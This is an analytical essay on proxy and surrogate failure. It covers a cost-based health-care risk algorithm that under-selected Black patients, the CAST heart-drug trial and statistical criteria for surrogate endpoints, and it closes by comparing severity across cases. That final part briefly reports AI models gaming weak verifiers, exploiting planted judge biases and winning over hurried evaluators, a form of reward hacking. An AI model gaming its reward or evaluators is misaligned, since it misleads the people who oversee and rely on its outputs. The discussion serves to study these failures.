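With tens of thousands of patients, random error largely averages out, so the main concern is error biased towards one group. If Black and White patients with the same score had equal needs, a measure could make Black patients look sicker only if its error was biased in that direction. If the errors had unrelated causes and were equally likely to be biased in either direction, the probability that all six measures (the count and the five clinical ones) would make Black patients look sicker would be 1 in 64.

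The six measures are not that independent. Diabetes and high blood pressure both damage the kidneys, and kidney disease can cause anaemia. If the measures' errors had an average correlation of 0.5, the six would be worth about 1.7 independent measures, according to the formula that Hossain and colleagues applied to AI judges. Their agreement is still evidence, and it is strongest between measures with different sources of error, such as a diagnosis code and a blood test.

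### Diagnoses also depend on access to care

A doctor has to see a patient before recording a diagnosis, so the barriers to care that lower a patient's costs may also shorten the list of recorded conditions. If they do, the main reference measure shares the proxy's error.

*Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (2024) compared electronic health records with people's own reports of their health in All of Us, a large American research database. For nearly thirty conditions, the records were less reliable for people who had delayed care or struggled to afford it. The study compared people by access to care, not by race, so applying its findings here relies on the separate evidence that Black patients had less access.

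Missing diagnoses would make the failure look smaller than it is. The table works this through with made-up recording rates.

| Conditions at the 97th percentile | White patients | Black patients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 3.8 | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| True number, if records capture 90% in both groups | 4.2 | 5.3 | 1.1 |
| True number, if records capture 90% and 80% | 4.2 | 6.0 | 1.8 |
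| True number, if records capture 75% and 95% | 5.1 | 5.1 | 0.0 |

The recorded difference overstates the true one only if doctors record Black patients' conditions more completely than White patients'. For there to be no true difference, they would have to record White patients' conditions at less than four-fifths of the rate for Black patients. This could happen, because Black patients spent more days in hospital (0.78 a year, compared with 0.50), and hospital stays also produce diagnoses. But Black patients had fewer outpatient visits, where doctors would usually find a chronic illness. The recorded difference of 26.3% is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

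Blood test results do not depend on a diagnosis, but they exist only for people who get tested. If Black patients tended to get tested only once they felt ill, the average result among those tested would be worse than the average for all Black patients with that score. Poor access to care would then make the count of diagnoses understate how sick Black patients are and the test results overstate it. Since both measures show Black patients as sicker, poor access alone cannot easily explain the finding, though it does leave the size of the difference uncertain.

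None of these measures captures illness in people who never see a doctor. Someone with untreated diabetes and no appointments has low costs, no diagnoses and no test results, and so appears healthy.

### The answer under three labels

An algorithm's *label* is the outcome it learns to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms on two-thirds of their data, changing only the label, and tested them on the remaining third. The labels were total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed in the top 3%.

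| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all avoidable costs | Share of all chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each of the three algorithms did best on the label it was trained to predict. The researchers describe them as performing similarly except in the racial composition of the groups they selected, but this makes the cost label look better than it was. The group with the highest predicted costs had 10.5% of all chronic conditions, while the group with the most predicted conditions had 14.8%, or 41% more.

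The regret from predicting cost depends on which column is used as the target. If the target is chronic conditions, predicting cost falls 4.3 percentage points short of the best of the three predictors. If it is avoidable cost, the shortfall is 2.8 points. If it is total cost, predicting cost has no regret, and predicting conditions falls 4.4 points short. Using total cost as the target isn't absurd, because the programme aims partly to save money. But Obermeyer and colleagues argue that such programmes mainly prevent emergencies and even raise some other costs, which favours avoidable cost over total cost.

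Avoidable cost is a useful check because poor access to care could make it overstate need where the count of diagnoses understates it. A patient who cannot get regular appointments may have low total costs but end up in the emergency department more often. The avoidable-cost and diagnosis-count labels both put many more Black patients in the top group than total cost did.

These results suggest that a developer who only changed the label could expect a share of around 27%, well below the simulated 46.5%. The simulation used the conditions that patients actually had in the year being predicted, which no algorithm knows in advance. As the paper describes it, the procedure also only replaced White patients with Black ones, and never added a sick White patient whose score was too low.

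Doctors made the final decision on most patients but did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if places had gone at random to people with the same scores, and 26.9% if they had gone to those with the most predicted health conditions at each score.

### Later re-analyses

The hospital's records are confidential, so Obermeyer and colleagues released synthetic data with similar statistical patterns. Later studies that use these data can describe the original patients only as accurately as the synthetic data do.

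Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, kept future cost as the label and changed the inputs. One model used all 150 available predictors. The other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographic details. However many patients were enrolled, the smaller model selected more Black patients and more patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions.

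They prove that, roughly, leaving out an input improves predictions of the target if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it is related to the proxy but is either unrelated to the target or related to it in the opposite direction. Past spending could plausibly be such an input. Among patients with the same recorded illnesses, it partly reflects how easily each one gets care, which helps predict next year's bills more than next year's illness.

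This qualifies a claim in the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide by Obermeyer and others. Manski (2021), in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*, quotes its advice to focus on the label, because an algorithm with a biased proxy as its label "will be biased *regardless* of the input variables you include". The claim and this result can both be right, because changing the inputs made the failure less severe, but the algorithm still predicted cost instead of need.

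Zanger-Tishler and colleagues treat recorded conditions as the "true label", so the access problem applies to their label too. It probably worked against their conclusion. If good access leads to more diagnoses as well as higher spending, past spending should predict recorded illness better than it predicts real illness. That should have favored the larger model, which included past spending, but the smaller model performed better without it.

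Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, converted the commercial score into a predicted number of conditions. Overall, the prediction was almost exactly right (1.35 predicted, 1.36 observed), but it understated Black patients' conditions by 0.65 more than White patients' (confidence interval 0.47 to 0.82).

They then grouped patients with similar medical histories. On average, the score was too low by 0.78 conditions in the sickest large group, which consisted of people with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, and too high in the four healthier groups. The sickest group contained 49% of Black patient-years and 33% of White ones, so part of the racial gap arose because the score was too low for very ill people of either race. A rough calculation from these figures, treating the four healthier groups as one, puts that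 part at about 0.2 of the 0.65. Most of the gap remained among patients with similar histories, and it was 0.61 in the sickest group.

*Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) found the same failure outside one hospital's data. It trained models to predict high spending in a nationally representative American survey, and they too carried over a racial gap in health.

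### When the health measure becomes the target

After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues took it to the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated it on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Replacing the cost label with an index of predicted health and predicted cost reduced the excess to 7,758, or by 84%. (These are totals for the whole dataset, so they are not comparable with the one extra condition per patient at the 97th percentile.)

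The 84% figure is weaker evidence than the original finding. If the health part of the index was the same count of conditions, as in the researchers' own experiments, then that count was used both as the training label and to test the result. Any condition that doctors had failed to record would be missing from both the label and the test. As Modenesi and colleagues point out, an audit against a recorded outcome cannot detect bias in that outcome. Blood pressure and blood sugar would be a better test of the new label, if they were not part of it.

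Using the number of chronic conditions as the label can also change how doctors record them. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) suggests this number as a natural replacement for cost, but notes that diagnosis codes exist mainly for billing and can be wrong. Once the count decides who gets a nurse, clinics have a reason to code more thoroughly, and they can do this most easily for patients who visit often. Suppose two patients each have five conditions. One comes every month, and her clinic records all five and adds a borderline sixth. The other comes once a year and has three on record. The algorithm will rank the first patient higher, although their needs are the same. A check against recorded conditions will agree with that ranking, so the measured gap will be zero and the whole failure will be in the residual error.

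This is a risk that none of these studies observed. A developer can guard against it by keeping at least one health measure out of both the label and the clinics' incentives. A health survey of a random sample of patients would work, because it could include people who rarely see a doctor.

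## Heart drugs that improved the surrogate and raised deaths

A patient's need for care does not appear in any hospital record, but deaths do, so researchers with enough time and patients can measure directly whether a drug prolongs life. Often they instead use a *surrogate endpoint*, a quicker measure such as blood pressure or tumour size. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested drugs that improved a surrogate and also counted deaths. More patients died on the drugs than on a placebo.

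### Extra heartbeats as a surrogate

Many people who survive a heart attack have early, extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Survivors who have them often are more likely to die suddenly. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppress these beats, so doctors hoped the drugs would save lives. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) gives the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two when the trial's first results came out.

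The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency, sponsored the trial to find out whether suppressing the beats removed the danger. According to NHLBI's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, beta blockers had already reduced deaths after heart attacks, but it was unclear whether they did so by suppressing arrhythmia or in some other way. An earlier pilot study of 500 patients had tested whether drugs could suppress the beats, but not whether suppression saved lives.

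### The run-in and the random assignment

Patients qualified if a portable recorder, worn for at least 18 hours, detected six or more extra beats an hour. Their hearts also had to pump out no more than 55% of the blood in the main chamber with each beat, or no more than 40% if the heart attack was at least 90 days old.

Patients then entered a run-in phase, in which all took encainide, flecainide or moricizine. They went on to the main trial only if they tolerated the drug and it cut their extra beats by at least 80% and their short runs of rapid beats by at least 90%. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 people had entered the run-in by the end of March 1989, and the researchers had randomly assigned 1,727 of them (75%) to continue on a drug or switch to a placebo.

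The run-in gave the theory its best chance, because the drugs had already improved the surrogate in every patient compared. If they then failed to save lives, the reason could not be that they had failed to suppress the beats. Because patients were assigned at random, the two groups differed only by chance before treatment, and the placebo group showed what would have happened without the drugs. A chatbot's A/B test has the same structure, though it would need to record harm to users as an outcome.

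### Absolute and relative risk

The trial's safety board reviewed the data in April 1989 and found so many deaths among patients on encainide and flecainide that the researchers stopped both drugs. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the totals from the final analysis, after an average follow-up of ten months.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) | Difference |
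|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 (5.7%) | 16 (2.2%) | +3.5 points |
| Other heart problems | 17 (2.3%) | 5 (0.7%) | +1.6 points |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 (0.4%) | 5 (0.7%) | −0.3 points |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) | +4.8 points |

Two calculations summarise the last row:

absolute increase in risk = 63/755 − 26/743 = 4.8 percentage points

relative risk = (63/755) / (26/743) = 2.4

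The drugs therefore caused about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The 95% confidence intervals are 2.5 to 7.2 percentage points for the absolute increase in mortality and 1.5 to 3.7 for the relative risk. If a doctor's only options are to prescribe one of these drugs or not, the regret of prescribing it equals the 4.8-point increase in mortality over that period.

The uncertainty here is mostly chance. Researchers rarely mistake whether someone has died, so the total in the last row has almost no residual error as a count of deaths. The split between causes is less certain, because a death certificate can name the wrong cause. A trial that counted only deaths from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, would have missed about a quarter of the extra deaths. Most of the extra deaths from other heart problems followed a new heart attack with shock (11 on the drugs,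 3 on placebo). Researchers did not know why the drugs had this effect.

Secondary metrics would have given no warning. Fainting, heart failure and nonfatal heart attacks did not differ between the two groups.

Trials that stop early tend to exaggerate effects, because a safety board is most likely to stop a trial when chance has widened the difference. In the 1989 report, 56 of 730 patients on the drugs died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo, a relative risk of 2.5. The final figure of 2.4 is close, but it includes nearly all the same patients, so it is not an independent check on the size of the harm, which is less certain than the direction.

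### Patients outside the comparison

The run-in also limits the 4.8 points to patients who entered the main trial. Wyse, Hallstrom and colleagues (1991), in *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial (CAST)*, followed 318 patients who survived the run-in but did not enter the main trial, mostly because the drugs had failed to suppress their extra beats or had caused side effects. Of these, 8.5% died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 4% of patients on placebo. The excluded patients had worse heart disease to begin with, and the difference was no longer significant when Wyse and colleagues compared them with similar placebo patients.

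The placebo group was therefore healthier than the full set of people who might have received these drugs. If the drugs had multiplied the risk of death by 2.4 in a group with twice the placebo group's death rate, the absolute harm would have been twice as large. Nobody tested whether the relative risk would have stayed the same in such a group.

The CAST results also leave out harm during the first days of treatment, because everyone in the run-in took an active drug and there was no placebo group. CAST-II continued with moricizine alone, which had shown no significant increase in deaths in the 1989 data. This time the researchers compared it with placebo or no treatment from the first dose. Within 14 days, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine had died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 without it, and the researchers stopped that trial as well.

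The trial can't support an estimate of extra deaths among the 200,000 people taking encainide or flecainide. Multiplying 200,000 by 4.8% gives about 9,700 extra deaths over ten months, but many of these people took the drugs for other rhythm problems and may never have had a heart attack, as the trial's patients had. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, argues that doctors made a similar mistake by extending the trial's findings to people with other heart diseases.

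### The surrogate paradox

Statisticians call it the *surrogate paradox* when a treatment improves a surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, but the treatment still makes the outcome worse. A made-up trial with 1,000 patients in each group shows how this can happen. The drug suppresses extra heartbeats in 80% of the patients who take it, and they disappear on their own in 20% of the placebo group.

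| | Placebo | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with beats suppressed | 200 | 800 |
| Deaths among them | 4 (2%) | 48 (6%) |
| Patients with beats not suppressed | 800 | 200 |
| Deaths among them | 48 (6%) | 20 (10%) |
| All deaths | 52 (5.2%) | 68 (6.8%) |

In both groups, the death rate is 4 percentage points lower among patients whose beats are suppressed. If suppression causes that difference, suppressing the beats in another 60% of patients should prevent 2.4 deaths per hundred patients. But the drug also causes 4 deaths per hundred in some way unrelated to the beats, for a net increase of 1.6.

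The real trials showed a similar pattern. Across CAST and CAST-II, patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had 41% fewer arrhythmic deaths and cardiac arrests than patients whose beats were hard to suppress, and 34% fewer after adjusting for other differences in their health. This is probably because easily suppressed beats are a sign of a healthier heart, but a doctor who followed only treated patients might have credited the drugs.

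The paradox can occur even when a treatment affects deaths only through the surrogate. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients have a mild form of a disease and 100 have a severe form. A good surrogate value lowers the risk of death by 1 percentage point in mild cases and by 10 percentage points in severe ones. The treatment raises the share of mild cases with a good value from 50% to 70%, but lowers it among severe cases from 60% to 20%. The surrogate improves in 180 people and worsens in 40, so it improves on average, but the treatment prevents 1.8 deaths among mild cases and causes 4 among severe ones.

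This is why *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) warns that knowing the direction of the surrogate's average causal effect on the outcome is not enough to rule out the paradox. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together do rule it out:

1. Patients with better surrogate values tend to have outcomes at least as good.
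2. The treatment shifts the whole distribution of surrogate values upwards, or leaves it alone.
3. At any given surrogate value, treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones.

The made-up drug meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because 6% of patients with suppressed beats die on the drug, compared with 2% on placebo. Checking the third condition directly requires measuring the outcome in people who take the drug, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary.

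### Prentice's criteria

The statistician Ross Prentice published the first formal account of what a surrogate must do in the same year that CAST stopped its first two drugs. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, defines a surrogate by what researchers can conclude from it: a valid test of whether treatments differ on the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether they differ on the true outcome. For an outcome such as death, his criteria amount to the following:

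1. Once the history of a patient's surrogate is known, the death rate no longer depends on the treatment.
2. The surrogate's history predicts the death rate.
3. The treatment's effect on the surrogate changes the average death rate, so that gains for some patients don't exactly cancel losses for others.

The first criterion is the demanding one because it requires the whole effect of treatment to show up in the surrogate. Prentice gives the example of breast cancer screening, where researchers might count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of deaths. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women without the diagnosis have very little risk of dying from breast cancer, whether or not they were screened. But it also has to be narrow enough that screened and unscreened women have the same risk after the diagnosis.

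Researchers can test the first criterion only with data on deaths, and the test can refute the criterion more easily than confirm it. A small trial may find no difference in death rates between treated and untreated patients with the same surrogate values because too few patients died.

The comparison can also mislead in a large trial. Someone whose extra beats disappear on placebo probably has a healthier heart than someone who needs a drug to suppress them, so the second person is more likely to die even if the drug does no harm. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes more generally that the criteria ignore common causes of the surrogate and the outcome, so meeting them does not establish that one treatment effect causes the other. Molenberghs et al. (2002) add that the criteria are equivalent to Prentice's definition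 only when the endpoints are binary, such as alive or dead.

As a guide to severity, Prentice's criteria are limited mainly because they concern whether treatments differ, not by how much. Prentice chose this deliberately because he thought a qualitative link would be much easier to apply. He was still "somewhat pessimistic" about finding surrogates that qualify, and cited a large prevention trial in which patients' blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol improved without the expected reduction in deaths from heart disease. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for writing up trials, describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

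### The proportion of an effect explained

Three years later, Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, replaced the yes-or-no question with a number:

proportion explained = 1 − (treatment effect after adjusting for the surrogate / treatment effect before adjusting)

If the surrogate accounts for the whole effect, adjusting for it leaves no effect, and the proportion explained is 100%. In one trial, 3,806 men with high cholesterol took either cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, or a placebo for an average of 7.4 years. Before adjustment, the drug's effect on heart attacks and deaths from heart disease was −0.261 on a logarithmic scale. Adjusting for cholesterol levels at one year reduced the effect to −0.131, so by this formula cholesterol explained about 50% of it.

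The 95% confidence interval for that 50% runs from 7% to 591%. Freedman and colleagues admit that this interval is too wide to be useful. It is so wide because the drug's effect was only about twice its standard error. Under the conditions they tabulate, even if a surrogate explained the whole treatment effect, a trial with an effect twice its standard error would have at most about a 39% chance of showing that the surrogate explained more than half. With an effect four times its standard error, the chance could rise to 92%, but such a trial would already have measured the effect on the outcome quite well.

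Despite its name, the quantity is not a true proportion, because it can be negative. In the made-up trial above, the drug raises deaths by 1.6 points overall and by 4 points among patients with the same surrogate status, so the formula gives 1 − 4/1.6, or −150%. A negative value indicates that the surrogate and the outcome moved in conflicting directions, but −150% makes no sense as a share of the effect.

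Unlike the transferred share, the proportion explained measures how much of the outcome's change went through the proxy. A drug that lowers cholesterol a lot but prevents very few heart attacks could still have a proportion explained of 100%.

### Validation across many trials

Judging a surrogate from one trial is difficult because one trial has only one treatment effect. With many trials, researchers can plot each treatment's effect on the surrogate against its effect on the outcome, and see how well the first predicts the second. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, describe two measures:

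- *Individual-level R²* is the share of the variation in patients' outcomes that their surrogate values account for.
- *Trial-level R²* is the share of the variation in treatment effects on the outcome, from one trial to another, that treatment effects on the surrogate account for.

Someone choosing between drugs needs the trial-level R². Extra heartbeats predict who will die, so they could have a fairly high individual-level R² and still be useless for predicting a drug's effect on deaths. Weir and Taylor quote British guidance that makes the same distinction and warns against relying on patient-level association alone.

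Neither R² comes with a value above which a surrogate is good enough. Germany's institute for assessing health care sets cut-offs. An alternative is the *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest effect on the surrogate that would justify concluding that the outcome will improve too. Suppose past trials suggest that every 10% reduction in extra beats prevents 0.3 deaths per hundred patients, and the prediction for a new drug has a margin of error of 1.2 deaths per hundred. The threshold would then be a 40% reduction, at which the predicted number of deaths prevented equals the margin of error.

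Unlike Prentice's criteria, this method predicts the size of a drug's effect on the outcome. But its margin of error covers only new drugs that resemble those in the earlier trials. In the made-up example, a drug that cuts extra beats by 80% should prevent between 1.2 and 3.6 deaths per hundred. Encainide and flecainide achieved that much suppression in the run-in, and caused 4.8 extra deaths per hundred. If they work differently from the earlier drugs, the earlier data would have given no sign of this danger. The method also needs many completed trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, which may not exist for a new disease or a new kind of treatment.

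### How bad the harm can be

A strong correlation before treatment places no useful limit on how much harm the treatment can do. If the made-up drug added 20 deaths per hundred instead of 4, the death rate on the drug would rise from 6.8% to 22.8%. The placebo column would stay the same, including the lower death rate among patients with suppressed beats, so nobody could tell from that column alone whether the drug added 4 deaths per hundred or 20.

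*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) describes work from 2021 that sets limits on the share of people for whom a favourable surrogate could hide harm from a treatment. It doesn't limit how severe that harm could be.

A surrogate that predicts survival for one class of drug may not do so for another. Beta blockers improved survival after heart attacks, apparently for reasons unrelated to suppressing extra beats, according to Maloney. Amiodarone suppressed arrhythmias in patients with heart failure and improved their hearts' pumping, but did not clearly help them live longer. Encainide and flecainide suppressed extra beats and raised deaths. The patients differed between these trials, so the drugs' mechanisms may not be the only reason for the different results, but suppressing arrhythmias was plainly a poor guide to survival.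 Prentice had already argued that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. He wrote that blood pressure might serve for comparing two drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol.

### The cost of waiting

Surrogates can still be a reasonable choice. *Five criteria for using a surrogate endpoint to predict treatment effect* (Baker, 2017) describes the choice as faster evaluation at the risk of misleading conclusions. Trials that use a surrogate can also need far fewer patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 3.5% to 2.5%, a trial needs about 4,600 patients per group. For the same chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 40% in the share of patients with suppressed beats, it needs about 80 per group. Always requiring the larger trial would prevent some useful drugs from being tested.

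Delaying approval also leads to deaths when a drug works. Suppose every drug that improves a certain surrogate either prevents one death per hundred patients a year or causes 4.8. Approving such drugs before the final results are in saves lives on balance only if fewer than about 17% of them are harmful, because 0.17 × 4.8 roughly equals 0.83 × 1. If the harmful drugs caused only one extra death per hundred, the threshold would be 50%. The decision therefore depends on both how common and how severe the failures are, and surrogate data are poor evidence on severity.

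Weir and Taylor recommend using conditional approval more often, in which patients get a drug because it improves a surrogate while a further trial measures the outcomes that matter to them. This seems the right compromise, provided the further trial takes place. Without it, doctors would see only the improving surrogate, and a harmful drug could stay in use indefinitely.

### What the death count leaves out

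Counting deaths solved the measurement problem in CAST only because the question was whether the drugs prolonged life. Doctors usually want to know how a patient "feels, functions or survives", in the standard definition that Weir and Taylor quote, and CAST mainly addressed survival. Its patients had few or no symptoms from their extra beats, so the drugs could relieve little discomfort. Someone whose irregular heartbeat makes daily life miserable might accept some added risk of death for relief, but the trial has no data on how much.

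Ten months is also a short part of most patients' remaining lives. A drug could cause early deaths and prevent more later ones. Nothing in CAST suggested that these drugs would, but the researchers could not ethically have kept patients on them to find out. The relative risk of 2.4 also counts every death equally, though most people would rather lose a few months at the end of a long illness than several healthy years.

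## Why the severity figures do not share a scale

The severity figure from the drug trial is 4.8 extra deaths per hundred patients, and the one from the maintainers' reviews is a gap of 24.2 points. The table lists both with the other five cases.

| Case | Proxy | Reference measure | Severity figure | Baseline | Largest known error in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic reward-model experiment | Small reward model's score | Gold reward model's score | Fall of the gold score from its peak, in standard deviations (a curve, not one number) | Starting policy, set to 0 | Size unknown, but it scored an absurd answer above a correct one |
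| Hurried evaluators | Training reward | People's approval | 18 to 24 points more wrong outputs accepted | Same model before training | Up to 58.5% of verdicts wrong |
| Rubric-trained models | Weak verifier's reward | Three AI judges using the same rubric | Judges rejected 65% (medicine) and 75% (science) of newly credited criteria, by weight | Checkpoint 25 steps earlier | Omissions in the rubric, which reversed the result on most prompts |
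| Coding agents | Automated tests | Maintainers' decisions | 24.2 points fewer successes | Human patches, 68% accepted | Rejection of 32% of patches that the projects had once merged |
| GPT-4o update | User ratings and usage | None published | None | Users who still had the old model | No reference to assess |
| Health-care algorithm | Predicted cost | Recorded chronic conditions | 26.3% more conditions among Black patients | White patients with the same score | Missed diagnoses, number unknown |
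| Heart drugs | Suppression of extra heartbeats | Deaths | 4.8 more deaths per hundred patients in ten months | Placebo group | Almost none for deaths, but no data on later years |

Sorting the severity column by size would put the rubrics at the top and the drugs that killed people at the bottom. That ranking is clearly wrong, and the reasons it fails also apply to comparisons that look more sensible, such as those between two reward models or two coding benchmarks.

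### Scores without a natural zero or unit

The gap between two reward-model scores depends on the scale of each model's scores. Suppose one system gains 3 on its proxy and 2 on the reference, while another gains 2 and 0.5. The gaps are 1 and 1.5, so the second system looks worse. Doubling every score from the first proxy does not change how it ranks answers, but it raises the first system's gap to 4, which makes the first system look worse. Wahi therefore warns against using the gap to compare unrelated benchmarks without calibration.

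Two reward functions can be numerically very close and still rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that this happens if you multiply a reward function by a tiny number and compare the result with the negative of the result. Multiplying the same function by a million changes its values greatly but leaves the ranking unchanged.

This problem extends beyond reward models to deaths, rejected patches and chronic conditions, even though these have a true zero. Most of the figures in the table are percentages, but percentages share a unit only if they are percentages of the same thing. The 4.8 is a share of patients, the 24.2 is a share of attempts at a coding problem, and the 75% is a share of the rubric weight that a verifier newly credited within 25 training steps. The denominator matters even within one study. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing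 PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the shortfall found in the same reviews is about 24 points when measured against all attempts, or roughly half when measured against the patches that passed the tests.

### What each remedy assumes

Researchers can remove the units by dividing a loss by the attainable range, but then they need to know the best and worst possible results. A loss of 20 points is half the range if the best system scores 80 and the worst scores 40. If someone thinks of a system that would score −320, the range becomes 400 and the same loss is 5%. A computer can find both ends of the range in a small simulation, but nobody knows them for a chatbot. The division also hides how much a loss matters, because losing half the range counts the same in a board game as in intensive care.

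Gao and colleagues used standard deviations for their gold scores, but the size of a standard deviation depends on the population that supplied the scores. A fall of 10 points is two standard deviations for a model whose scores have a standard deviation of 5, but half of one if the standard deviation is 20.

The transferred share does not measure how much harm the failure does. It is 0% both for an advertising system whose extra clicks bring no sales and for a hospital system whose higher score brings no better care.

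Exploitation rates count all exploits equally or weight them only by each criterion's importance in the rubric. An answer wrongly credited with a disclaimer then counts as much as one wrongly credited with a drug warning of the same weight. The ranking of domains can also depend on whether we compare final rates or increases. In the runs with a weak verifier, Mahmoud and colleagues measured a higher final exploitation rate in science than in medicine, but the rate had risen by 26 points in medicine and by only 12 in science.

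Choosing a different quantity can reverse a ranking even when all the scores are on one scale and both systems start with no gap:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy gain | 10 | 40 |
| Reference gain | 0 | 20 |
| Measured gap | 10 | 20 |
| Transferred share | 0% | 50% |

B is worse by measured gap, but A is worse by transferred share. This can happen because a large enough proxy gain leaves a larger gap even when a greater share of the gain is real. A performance forecast based on the proxy would be off by twice as much for B as for A, but someone who paid for the optimisation got nothing from A. If the reference is right, B's users are 20 points better off than before, so it would be odd to call B the more severe failure without saying by which measure.

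The most promising way to compare the figures is to convert every loss into one unit, such as money or years of healthy life, but a ranking of all seven cases would then depend mostly on conversion rates that none of the seven studies measured. Health economists use this method to compare treatments, and it would work for two drug trials, or for two coding agents whose rejected patches waste maintainers' time. To rank all seven cases, someone would have to decide how many rejected patches are as bad as one death, and how bad it is to be flattered about a quarrel.

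### Different kinds of optimisation

A proxy that holds up under light optimisation may fail under heavy optimisation, so a fair test of which proxy is more fragile would optimise each by the same amount. The cases have no common unit of optimisation. Wahi lists typical budgets for changing an AI system: computing power and data for training, the number of samples for best-of-n, and tokens or edits for revising a prompt. Even the number of edits is a poor measure, because one line can change a model's behaviour substantially while a long addition changes little. Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence does not allow a fair comparison either, even between best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

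The medical cases involved different kinds of optimisation that can't be measured in training steps. The hospital algorithm's developers fitted a model to costs, and the drug trial used a run-in period to select patients.

The amount of optimization matters because a failure can appear suddenly. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on errors in automated checking, describes an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in an AI judge. Models learned to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. They took longer to exploit biases that were less closely tied to the task. If the experiment had stopped at step 60, it would have found no failure. Wahi cites theoretical work on selecting among outputs in which the true reward can rise and then fall, rise throughout, fall immediately, or fall and later recover.

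Someone deciding whether to keep using a system needs to know what it does, and the amount of optimisation behind it hardly matters. Each severity figure is therefore worth taking seriously on its own. But comparing the figures is not enough to conclude that user ratings are a more fragile proxy than automated tests, because a bad proxy under light optimisation can produce the same figure as a good one under heavy optimisation.

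### Better references find more failures

Suppose 30% of one system's outputs are failures and its reference catches 90% of them. In another system, 40% are failures and the reference catches half. If neither reference raises false alarms, the reported failure rates will be 27% and 20%, so the first system will look worse even though it fails less often.

References differ widely in accuracy. In *Checking the Checkers*, 18 AI judges had balanced accuracies from 55.65% to 84.81% on the harder half of a set of disputed rubric criteria, where guessing gives 50%. The synthesis also describes models trained against judges that reason before giving a verdict. These models produced outputs that also fooled the gold judge and won 89.6% of creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard-V2, a chatbot benchmark. A study that measured severity as the gap between the training judge and that gold judge would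 probably have found little proxy failure.

At the other extreme, the 4.8 points come from a count of deaths, so they include nearly the whole effect on survival over those ten months. The heart drugs' failure looks more severe than one measured against a poor reference partly because researchers could see all of it.

If people grade a sample of the optimised system's outputs, researchers can estimate the reference's error and correct for it. They could then compare two corrected figures for the same kind of failure, at least when the figures' margins of error do not overlap. But only the study of hurried evaluators had a known answer for every output. For most of the other cases, nobody has the grades this correction needs.

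### How cases become known

Doctors remember CAST because the drugs killed people, and OpenAI explained its GPT-4o update at length because the company had to withdraw it. Surrogates and rewards that work well enough rarely become case studies. Other cases became known because there happened to be something to check the proxy against, such as diagnoses in a hospital's records or maintainers willing to review old issues. Failures that nobody could check are missing from the table, and they may be milder or worse than those in it.

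By contrast, Karwowski and colleagues included successes in their sample, and only 19.3% of their 30,400 simulated results showed a drop in the true reward. The sizes of these drops followed a roughly exponential distribution, with many small drops and a few large ones.

A selected sample could make proxy failure look more common and more severe than it is. Suppose researchers published only drops more than twice the average size. If drop sizes followed an exponential distribution, about 14% of drops would qualify, and their mean size would be three times that of all drops. It would be about 16 times the average over all runs, counting runs without a drop as zero. Someone who read only the published cases would think proxy failure was universal and severe.

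Selection undermines conclusions that people might draw from ranking these seven cases, such as that proxies fail worse in medicine than in AI. Selection alone would not prevent the ranking, because it does not change what happened in any one case. The heart drugs would have caused the same deaths even if a hundred other surrogates had worked perfectly. But selection can still exaggerate a single figure when chance helped make the failure large enough to notice.

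### Comparisons under one protocol

Many of these problems disappear when one team measures several systems with the same reference, prompts, units and amount of optimisation. Ulurmak and Kurban avoided comparing numbers from different papers when differences in protocol meant that the numbers estimated different quantities.

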